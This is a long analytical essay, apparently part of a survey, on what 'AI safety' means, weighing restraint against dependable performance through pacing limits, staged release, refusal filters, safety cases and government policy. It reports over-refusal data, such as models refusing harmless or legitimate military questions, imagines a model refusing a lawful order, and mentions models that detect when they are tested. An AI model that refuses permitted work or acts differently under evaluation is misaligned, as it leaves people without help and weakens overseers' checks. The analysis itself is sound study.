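Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one quarter. If OpenAI's model treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity is ln 4, about 1.39. If Anthropic's model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average is ln 2, about 0.69 per token. Anthropic's model would appear much closer to the limit, even though both models predict the word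 equally well. Testers could largely correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could game a perplexity limit by training a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass under any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Perplexity can also mislead when no one is cheating, because it penalizes misplaced confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains that a model that becomes more accurate can still score worse if its confidence grows faster than its accuracy.

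Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang, in which companies under a limit keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone stole the methods or a company broke the agreement, AI abilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. The group still thinks the proposal would do more good than harm, because an imperfect standard can be amended and delay has some value even if part of it is later lost. They would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Anthropic seems to be thinking along similar lines. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its AI research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents.

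### Holding back on release

A company that releases a model in stages can learn from a small group of users before a large one and give others time to prepare. For example, if a model is good at finding security flaws, software maintainers would want access to it before attackers have it, so that they can patch the flaws first.

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The model could write a passable page of text from a short prompt. OpenAI first published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 1.5 billion in the full version. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had built a detector that recognised the full model's writing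 about 95% of the time.

Nobody knew in February 2019 whether GPT-2 was dangerous, and nine months was a reasonable time for OpenAI to withhold the full model to find out. Critics took the episode as proof that the danger had been hype. It was a poor test of restraint against determined rivals, because two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released it.

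Companies have since written frontier safety frameworks that state in advance what would make them hold back. One common threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards before release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. OpenAI's framework has a higher level, "Critical", that requires safeguards even during development.

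These are capability thresholds, which differ from the risk thresholds that engineers use. A capability threshold concerns what a model could help somebody do. Estimating risk also requires estimating how many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how much harm would follow. Those numbers are mostly guesses, so companies use capability as a stand-in for risk.

One way to close the gap would be to require each developer, before deploying a model, to convince outside auditors that it is safe, using a safety case like those engineers write. Westover doubts that this can work yet, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that commercial pressure would lead auditors to approve weak cases. This is a fair warning about bad safety cases but an odd reason to give up on them, because a strict auditor would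 reject a weak case and development would halt, which is roughly what Westover wants.

A company can offer different levels of access to the same model. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. The arrangement makes sense because a request often looks the same whoever sends it. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both ask a model to find the flaws in the hospital's software. Checking applicants sometimes lets the company distinguish between them, which it can't do by filtering requests alone. Later that month Amodei also announced that Anthropic would not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse had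 improved.

### Holding back on use

After releasing a model, a developer can limit its use through usage policies, contracts, filters and trained refusals. A usage policy sets rules for every customer, and the developer enforces it mainly by closing accounts. A contract can set rules for a single customer, as Anthropic's did when it barred the Pentagon from using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both kinds of rules can take account of purpose, since people can investigate what a customer is doing, but enforcement usually comes after a violation. Filters and trained refusals work immediately. A filter is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks some of them, and a developer can change it without retraining the model. With trained refusals, the model itself declines certain requests.

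Both will sometimes refuse legitimate requests. Suppose that people send a model 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 legitimate, and that the developer can choose between two filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests let through | 5 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 396 | about 50 |

Filter A stops 15 more harmful requests and refuses about 346 more legitimate ones. It is the better choice only if letting one harmful request through does more than about 23 times (346 ÷ 15) as much harm as refusing one legitimate request.

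For a public chatbot, that is an easy test to pass. A wrongful refusal usually costs somebody a few minutes and some irritation, while a harmful success might help a person poison a water supply. The developer should choose filter A. (It may want a different rule for some subjects. A parent asking what to do about a child who has swallowed pills should get an answer.)

Now suppose a field commander asks which of two bridges will hold an ambulance convoy under fire. A refusal could lead to deaths, so it might be nearly as bad as a harmful success, which would make filter B better. Harmful requests are probably also rarer on a military network with vetted users. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, filter A would on average stop 0.15 more harmful requests than filter B and refuse about 350 more legitimate ones. A harmful success would then have to be about 2,300 times as bad as a wrongful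 refusal to justify using filter A.

An intruder on the network, or an officer planning a massacre, might still do harm on that scale. An army could also make refusals less harmful by sending each refused request to a human expert, if one were available. But if a developer tunes a model's refusals for the public and sells the same model to an army, the filter will probably be wrong for one of them.

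Measured refusal rates vary widely with the model and the questions. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Most models have improved since, though Claude Opus 5.5 still refused a few of the harmless questions that Kelly and colleagues set.

In 2026 researchers at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for armed forces, tested how often AI models refuse military questions. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the questions and considered them all legitimate. The most reluctant of the 34 models rejected 98.2% of them. EdgeRunner has an interest in showing that ordinary models don't suit soldiers, and the questions concentrated on subjects such as violence and terrorism, where refusals are likely. A commander who mostly asked about fuel and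 weather would get far fewer refusals. Still, a model that won't answer questions about explosives is of little use to a soldier who needs those answers, even if it helps with fuel.

Developers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested filters against 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. They did better than filter A and filter B on both counts, but they covered a narrow range of subjects and added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model.

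### The case for restraint and its weak points

The general argument for restraint has four premises:

1. Some harms from advanced AI would be too severe to learn from afterwards.
2. AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to understand, monitor and secure it.
3. Holding back would give people time to catch up, and they would use it.
4. That time is worth more than what people lose by waiting.

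The claim about severe harms separates this argument from ordinary engineering. If a mistake is survivable, releasing carefully and learning from the result is often best, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Amodei's list of dangers includes bioterrorism and the loss of control of AI systems, which might leave no chance to learn. Nobody has seen either happen with AI, so the evidence is indirect. But a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify considerable caution, and someone who puts that chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% may both want some restraint.

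There is better evidence that abilities are outpacing oversight, at least on abilities. Cotra and Denain's sevenfold acceleration comes from a single company's measurements, but it is large. The evidence on oversight is a forecast, though an awkward one for OpenAI to publish. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

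Many of the objections concern time. If Gould and Bostock are right, the waits now under discussion would gain weeks or months. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years, and colleagues at the AI Futures Project have published a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. On Lifland's view, 126 days would hardly matter by themselves, but Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it would give companies practice at waiting. This seems the best reply to the objections about time, because a company that has never held a model back for two weeks is unlikely to manage a year when it needs to.

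A company that delays for safety may also lose its lead to rivals. According to Amodei, the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a company's three-month lead over its nearest competitor. Amodei concludes that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland accepts much the same facts but concludes that the United States should pause now, because its lead is too short for the safety work. Lifland argues that it should use the pause to show China that it is serious, and try to negotiate a slowdown for everyone. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

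Amodei's other answer is what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Recent events offer some support for the idea that one company's openness encourages others. Pachocki cited Amodei's September essay when he published OpenAI's figures, and Kaplan published Anthropic's less than two weeks later, "responding in kind". But a graph is easy to share, and no rival has yet announced a delay to match Anthropic's six weeks.

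Waiting does harm even if everybody does it. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and long delays to useful medicines would mean more such deaths. A six-week delay would do little harm compared with a fourteen-year one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anyone who weighs the cures against the risks needs an argument for that claim, because the cures count for much less if people don't survive to use them.

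Restraint also concentrates access. When a company withholds a model from the public, its own staff and the organisations it approves can still use it. Altman and Brockman themselves say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, yet limits that a few leading companies agree among themselves could protect those companies from newcomers. The plan for 2040 aims to reduce this risk by spreading power across more companies and countries during the delay, and by forcing the companies to be more open. Waiting periods also help because they restrict the developer's own use of its model. Selective release has no such built-in protection. A small hospital may need Mythos to find the holes in its systems as much as a large security firm does, but the firm is more likely to have staff who can complete the application.

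## Whether the two senses are one concept

Restraint and dependable performance are both meant to prevent harm, so a broad enough definition might cover both. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have proposed one, while safety engineers have mostly complained that the meaning of "safety" has changed too much.

### A definition of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, covers biased hiring software as well as machines that escape human control. They compare it with two narrower accounts. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety only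 if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating risks.

Many researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked. But philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people think they are applying, from the operative concept, which governs how they actually use a word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find both in Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it is particularly concerned with existential risk.

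*Whose Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort research papers by subject. It defined AI safety as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, because that definition had become dominant in AI companies' safety frameworks. Most work on social bias in language models was therefore classed as "AI ethics". Yet *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety, found a much broader range of concerns. Which concept the term refers to seems to depend on whose usage one studies.

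Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a concept of AI safety by whether it explains what the field's central projects have in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm.

On the first criterion, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of what was in its training text, so the Catastrophic Conception would separate the two problems arbitrarily. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, which has been central to the field.

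To apply the other criterion, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. The community with the broad definition supports whatever work it expects to prevent the most harm, while the other two rule out some useful projects in advance. They argue that a broad field would not neglect catastrophes, because work on them would still get priority wherever it was expected to prevent more harm, though no longer automatically.

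This part of the argument proves less than it seems to, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the broad community chooses projects by how much harm they will prevent. A real community could adopt the same definition and choose badly. A funder could also divide its money sensibly between a narrow field called AI safety and another called AI ethics. The argument needs evidence that the labels themselves affect how money and attention are allocated. That is plausible, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, but they don't measure the effect.

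Their definition also applies to research, not to systems. A study of how to make a summariser more accurate and a proposal to license large training runs would both be AI safety, so restraint and dependable performance would belong to one field. But a project counts because of its aim, even if it fails, so nobody can use the definition to decide whether a particular summariser is safe or whether a company was right to withhold it.

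### How "safety" came to cover more harms

Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning has changed, without recommending a definition. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that the meanings of words about harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word expanded horizontally to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and vertically to cover milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act.

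Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition of safety, which concerns health, property and the environment, and find that the term has crept horizontally and vertically in AI. Horizontally, it now includes existential risks and systemic injustices, such as biased lending decisions and damage to democracy. Vertically, it now includes effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, such as a lonely person's dependence on a chatbot. They think the technology itself drove much of this. Unlike older technologies such as boilers, AI systems can flatter people and turn down their loan applications.

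They see benefits in the change, because people assessing a system look for harms they would once have missed, and anyone writing a safety case has to state which harms it covers.

The vagueness of "safety" also has drawbacks. Researchers quarrel about what belongs in the field, and the word may end up meaning very little. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety regulator responsible for discrimination too. Vagueness also makes "safetywashing" easier, where a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but they ask people to be explicit about which meaning they have in mind.

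Existential risk fits poorly as an example of horizontal creep, because killing everyone is still harm to human health, on a vastly larger scale. Fearnley and Habli later mention a harm that is new in kind, in which people survive but lose control over their own future. The chronology also fits poorly, since catastrophe was part of what "AI safety" meant from early on, and the spread to bias and wellbeing was arguably the later change. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing AI safety with safety in general, as well as the present with the past.

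Concept creep also does little to explain the split between restraint and dependable performance. The two people at the intelligence agency who disagree about the summariser may be worried about the same harm, civilian deaths in a mistaken strike, but one relies on a ban to prevent it and the other on a test. They would still disagree if everyone went back to the engineers' original list of harms.

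### The charge of safety revisionism

Khlaaf and Myers West are much more hostile to the new meanings. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing the established terms and methods of safety engineering with ill-defined alternatives. As a result, they argue, unproven systems enter military use.

One of Khlaaf and Myers West's examples is the safety case. Engineers first need a threshold, which should reflect what society will tolerate, and then write a safety case to show that a system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework, they argue, instead uses the safety case to set the threshold itself. Another example is red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether it notices and responds. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers, which reveals little about how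 a particular military system will behave in the field.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that because no public body has set a risk threshold for AI, companies have used their own tests of general capabilities and alignment instead. The companies describe these tests in words that officials associate with military safety standards. In their account, officials then approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety", and the fear of falling behind China discourages closer scrutiny. Their example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. It chose to evaluate general capabilities, and its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

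The case that the terms have changed is good, but the case that this change helps get systems deployed is weaker. Task Force Lima may show that the Pentagon chose the wrong tests, but it doesn't show that borrowed vocabulary persuaded anyone. An army in a hurry might skip the engineering no matter what the companies called their evaluations. The charge also groups together people who want very different things. Many of those most worried about catastrophe have asked companies to stop training more powerful models, which would be unlikely to speed up military use of those models.

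Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism but want to repair the AI version of the safety case. They mainly object that AI developers tend to build a model, test it, and only then argue that it is safe to deploy because they found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, the argument begins with the design. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and a simulated bird-strike test is only one piece of the evidence. For an AI model, those decisions might include changing the training data to limit what the model learns about weapons. Developers could adopt this advice without giving up their concern with catastrophe.

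### The reply from catastrophic-risk researchers

People who work on catastrophic risk also have doubts about borrowing from engineering. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) complained that many proposed regulations fail to confront the "technical and strategic realities" of creating powerful AI safely.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability, but nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model is below a risk limit. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one expected death a year from the help a model gives to makers of biological weapons. Estimating that number means multiplying three guesses, about how many people would try, how often they would succeed because of the model, and how many people would die each time. If each guess could be ten times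 too high or too low, the result could be a thousand times too high or too low, so an estimate of one death a year could mean anything from one death in a thousand years to a thousand deaths a year. The regulator would learn almost nothing from it. Evaluators can, however, test and retest whether a model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators would reach the same answer.

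Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates improve, they recommend using the risk thresholds more directly. They also think regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, a view close to Khlaaf and Myers West's position on who should decide.

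This is a good defence of capability thresholds for dangers that have no accident record, but it doesn't help a company that wants to sell a model for choosing targets. Engineers can count errors in that task, and a test showing that the model cannot help to make a virus is no evidence that it can find a convoy. The charge of revisionism is fair against anyone who offers such a test as proof that a model is fit for the battlefield, but not against a researcher who offers it as evidence about viruses.

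### Four test cases

The four cases below make the definitions easier to compare. In them, "dependable performance" has the engineers' meaning, and the narrower definition from Lin and colleagues covers only unintended harm.

Suppose an army uses a perfectly reliable targeting system to find and kill civilians in an unlawful campaign. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives a similar example, in which people with malicious intent use accurate facial recognition to marginalise a group. The targeting system is safe under Lin and colleagues' definition, because the harm is intended. A supporter of restraint would say that nobody should have supplied it. For the engineers, whether it is safe depends on whether they count harm to the people the user means to hurt.

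An erratic model in a laboratory often gives wrong answers, but nobody acts on them and the model has no access to other systems. For engineers, this setting is safe enough. Dobbe makes the same point about weather forecasts in aviation, which can be wrong without causing accidents because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Lin and colleagues, however, treat safety as a property that a system should keep even when its deployment conditions are uncertain, and the erratic model doesn't have that property in any setting. A supporter of restraint would be content as long as the model stayed in the laboratory.

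A model planning a route to evacuate wounded soldiers might refuse a commander's lawful order to plan the next stage, which crosses a minefield, because the request mentions explosives. The army would call the model unreliable, but the developer might call it reliable if it was specified to refuse every request about explosives. The safeguard has worked as a restraint, but the model has failed to perform dependably if the soldiers have no other way to find a route. If the order were to bomb a bridge instead, refusing might save people on the bridge and endanger the troops who needed it destroyed, and the engineers would find it harder to reach a verdict.

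Suppose a model correctly answers a would-be attacker's questions about a biological weapon. The model is reliable, but its developer has failed to exercise restraint. Engineers should also call the model unsafe because, as Singhal notes, designers are expected to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. Lin and colleagues would treat the case as a security failure if the attacker had to trick the model. If the model simply answered, their definitions give no clear result, because the user intended the harm and the developer did not.

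| Case | Reliable? | Safe as dependable performance? | Safe by Lin and colleagues' definition? | Safe as restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate targeting in an unlawful campaign | Yes | Depends on whether intended victims count | Yes | No |
| Erratic model in the laboratory | No | Yes, while nobody relies on it | No | Yes |
| Refusal of a lawful order in mid-mission | No, by the army's specification | No, if people depend on the answer | No, if the refusal causes harm | Yes |
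| Accurate help with a biological weapon | Yes | No | Unclear | No |

Reliability and restraint give opposite answers in every row. Dependable performance agrees with restraint about the laboratory and the biological weapon, and clearly disagrees only about the refusal. These are extreme cases, and all the definitions would agree about most everyday uses. But much of the apparent conflict between the two senses of safety is between restraint and reliability, and careful engineers don't equate reliability with safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition has no column because it doesn't apply to systems. Under it, research aimed at preventing the harm in any of the four cases would count as AI safety.

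The biological weapon also raises the question of how much a model can infer about its user's purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email apart from luring people to a harmful link. A model that had to refuse every request for one would have to refuse to write emails. Similarly, a developer could be certain that a model would not assist bioterrorists only by making it refuse all bioengineering requests. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model as well. The reply is more persuasive now than it was in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor were discussing models that mostly repeated what people could find online. Developers have a better reason to train some refusals into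 a model that can coach a novice through laboratory work, even if those refusals frustrate a few biologists.

### Two means to one end

The cases suggest a way to unify the two senses. Perhaps restraint and reliability are both means of reducing risk to an acceptable level.

The agency's summariser shows how this could work. The invented figures used earlier gave about 0.7 wrongful strikes a year. Suppose the agency then bans the use of summaries for targeting, and people obey the ban so well that commanders act on only one misplaced position in a thousand, instead of one in ten. Or suppose there is no ban, but the developer makes the model a hundred times more accurate:

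| | Bad summaries a year | Share that misplace protected people | Share acted on | Wrongful strikes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 730 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.73 |
| With the ban | 730 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0073 |
| With a better model | 7.3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.0073 |

The ban and the better model reduce the risk by the same amount. An engineer could recommend either, or both, in the same sense of "safe".

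This also helps explain when people favor restraint. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts but did not ask them which remedies work. It does note that a catastrophic risk that nobody can effectively reduce might call for restricting deployment or a moratorium on development, while a moderate risk that is easy to fix might call for something else. Someone can therefore consistently want a ban on one use of AI and ordinary testing for another.

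In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) look for practical links between the two approaches. They use "upstream safety" for work on the dangerous abilities of a general model, whatever its eventual use, and "downstream safety" for engineers' assessment of a system in its setting. They suggest that developers could analyse safeguards much as engineers analyse layers of protection in a machine.

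Suppose a trained refusal, a filter and a check on the user's account each miss one harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same request one time in a million. But if any disguised wording that gets past the refusal also gets past the filter, those two protect no better than one, and the figure rises to one in 10,000. Engineers call this a common-mode failure and have decades of experience looking for it, so their methods could improve restraint on deployment.

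The two means are not always interchangeable. If the summariser became ten times more accurate and commanders responded by acting on every position it gave, there would still be 0.73 wrongful strikes a year. Making a model more reliable at answering an attacker's questions about biological weapons increases the risk, so the developer has to hold something back or somebody else has to provide a defence, such as a vaccine.

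Some also dispute the goal of reducing risk to an acceptable level. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, argues that safety aims to eliminate loss in all foreseen conditions, whereas risk management only keeps the probability of loss below a tolerable level. This is a useful warning, since a team that has met its threshold may stop looking for hazards it could easily remove. But someone still has to decide when to put a system to use, and in doing so accepts that the analysis may have missed something, so the question of acceptable risk is hard to avoid.

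### Who decides what is acceptable

People can agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about what is acceptable. Two AI systems might each expose a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death every year. With one system, the deaths are separate accidents, so on average one person dies a year. With the other, there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that all million people die together. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

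Risk analysts distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that democracies weigh both. If one imaginary system kills people in separate accidents and another kills them all at once, the two can have the same individual risk but very different societal risks. No calculation can settle how much worse it is for everyone to die at once. People who favour restraint often have something like the single disaster in mind, while people who want better testing tend to think of the separate accidents.

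Developers make many of these judgements themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it defined its risk tolerance, because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept. Singhal regards this as a difference between safety, which must meet the level of risk that a society will tolerate, and security, which enforces a policy that its owner writes. On this account, frontier safety frameworks would be mostly security, however strict they were.

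Khlaaf and Myers West would give the decision to bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the courts. That would be more legitimate than leaving it to companies, but such a body would still need to choose among experts, and those in the 2026 survey differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes are. Better democracy at home would also not change who bears the risk. A patient who accepts the risk of an operation bears it personally, but when a country accepts the risk of a targeting system, most of that risk may fall on people in another country, who have no vote.

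An army, a developer and a village near the front all want the risk to be acceptable, but they can disagree about what counts as acceptable, just as a buyer and a seller can disagree about what price is fair.

### Whether a wrongful purpose is a safety matter

The unlawful campaign is harder to fit into the proposal because the system does what its user wants. Khlaaf and Myers West are inconsistent about such cases. In one section they write that safety-critical risks concern harm that arises while a system is trying to meet its intent, "and not the intent itself". In the next, they say that safety means preventing harm to the surroundings, "including due to the system intent itself". Only the second statement would make the unlawful campaign a safety matter.

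There are good reasons to include it. A death is the same harm to the victim whether or not somebody intended it. Engineers also have a method for assessing whether a system is safe when nothing malfunctions. McDermid and colleagues describe how carmakers, in particular, now assess the "safety of the intended function", because a self-driving car may cause an accident without any part failing.

However, a weapon is supposed to hurt people. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves write of testing military technology so that it prevents casualties while maximising the destruction of "intended adversaries" within the limits of humanitarian law. Lawful harm to an enemy is evidently not a safety failure, so the law has to determine which harms count as failures. The same targeting system, with the same hit rate, would then be safe in a lawful campaign and unsafe in an unlawful one. Engineers are used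 to safety verdicts that depend on conditions such as the weather or the layout of a road, but they can't test whether a campaign is lawful.

It seems best to count the intended victims among the people a system may harm, if only because leaving them out would let an army call a massacre safe. But the reason for refusing to take part in a massacre has little to do with how much risk is acceptable, since the massacre would still be wrong if it killed ten people instead of ten thousand. A rule that forbids a developer's model from taking part is a prohibition, and describing it as a way to reduce risk to an acceptable level misstates the reason for the rule.

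Some restraint may not concern safety at all. A government could use AI to watch its whole population accurately without injuring anyone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include surveillance among the social harms that AI safety should study, so on their definition research into preventing it would belong to the field. But they leave out questions of power and legitimacy, which people don't naturally put in terms of reducing harm. One such question is whether a government has the right to watch everybody, even if nobody comes to harm. A developer that forbids mass surveillance because it thinks governments have no such right is showing restraint, but it might be clearer to call its reason political than safety.

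## How civil policy has used the word

Civil governments began to build policy around the phrase "AI safety" in 2023, but few of their texts state openly whether it means restraint or dependable performance. The actions a text requires are usually a better guide to its meaning than the word "safety" itself.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the first institutes

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI should be safe throughout its design, development, deployment and use. They gave developers of the most capable models a particular responsibility to test those models, but the declaration put no legal duty on anyone. Many of the tests under discussion looked for dangerous abilities that call for restraint, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than for dependable performance.

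At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. "Safety" here plainly means restraint, though each company chose its own thresholds and no regulator could enforce the commitments.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute's job was to test advanced models, do research and share information. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in August 2024 it signed agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither institute could block a release, and the British government said its institute would not declare any system safe.

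The only binding American duty of the period came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results, but did not make them wait for permission. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Vance in Paris

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He complained about "hand-wringing" and argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, so his objection was to restraint. He acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain.

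Vance also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from getting them. He therefore supported limits on who could have the technology, even though he opposed restraint on American developers. The speech created no duties, but American officials could tell from it that they should avoid the word "safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

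### Two institutes change their names

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his country's institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | Stated tasks before | Stated tasks after |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test advanced models for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control; do research; share information | Study help with weapons, cyber attacks and crime; set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office; no focus on bias or free speech |
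| United States | Develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content; provide places to test for emerging risks | Test for cyber, biological and chemical risks; make voluntary agreements with developers; assess foreign models; oppose burdensome foreign regulation |

Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and he was mostly right. Later in 2025 the institute launched a fund for alignment research, and its December review of AI trends covered people's use of chatbots for emotional support, which has little to do with security. The clearest loss was work on bias, though under the Bletchley agenda that subject already fell largely to others.

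The American institute changed more. Lutnick presented the new name as a break with "censorship and regulations". *Wired* had reported in March that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in its research partners. The centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities but also took on a role in the competition with China. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable than American models and easier to hijack. It also measured how often the DeepSeek models repeated the Chinese government's narratives.

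Neither change added or removed a legal duty for any company, since neither institute could block a model before or after. The names did influence other countries. The international network of safety institutes dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an "AI Security Institute", according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so the choice may matter less in German than in English.

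### Two approaches in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models.

The rules for high-risk systems resemble those for machinery or lifts. High-risk systems include AI that helps control dangerous equipment and AI used for certain decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview. The Act defines risk much as safety engineers do. Providers must look for hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must also keep records, make the system accurate enough for its purpose and design it so people can oversee it.

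Under the EU AI Act, a company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to find out how often the software wrongly rejects qualified people and make sure a recruiter can overrule it. Safety here means dependable performance, but the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so an unfair rejection counts as a harm even though nobody is injured. The Act does not specify an acceptable error rate, which leaves much of that judgement to the provider. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

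The Act treats general-purpose models differently because nobody can list all their uses. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That figure is a rough proxy for capability and does not measure how often the model makes mistakes. Providers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's voluntary code for meeting these duties has a chapter called "Safety and Security", whose signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

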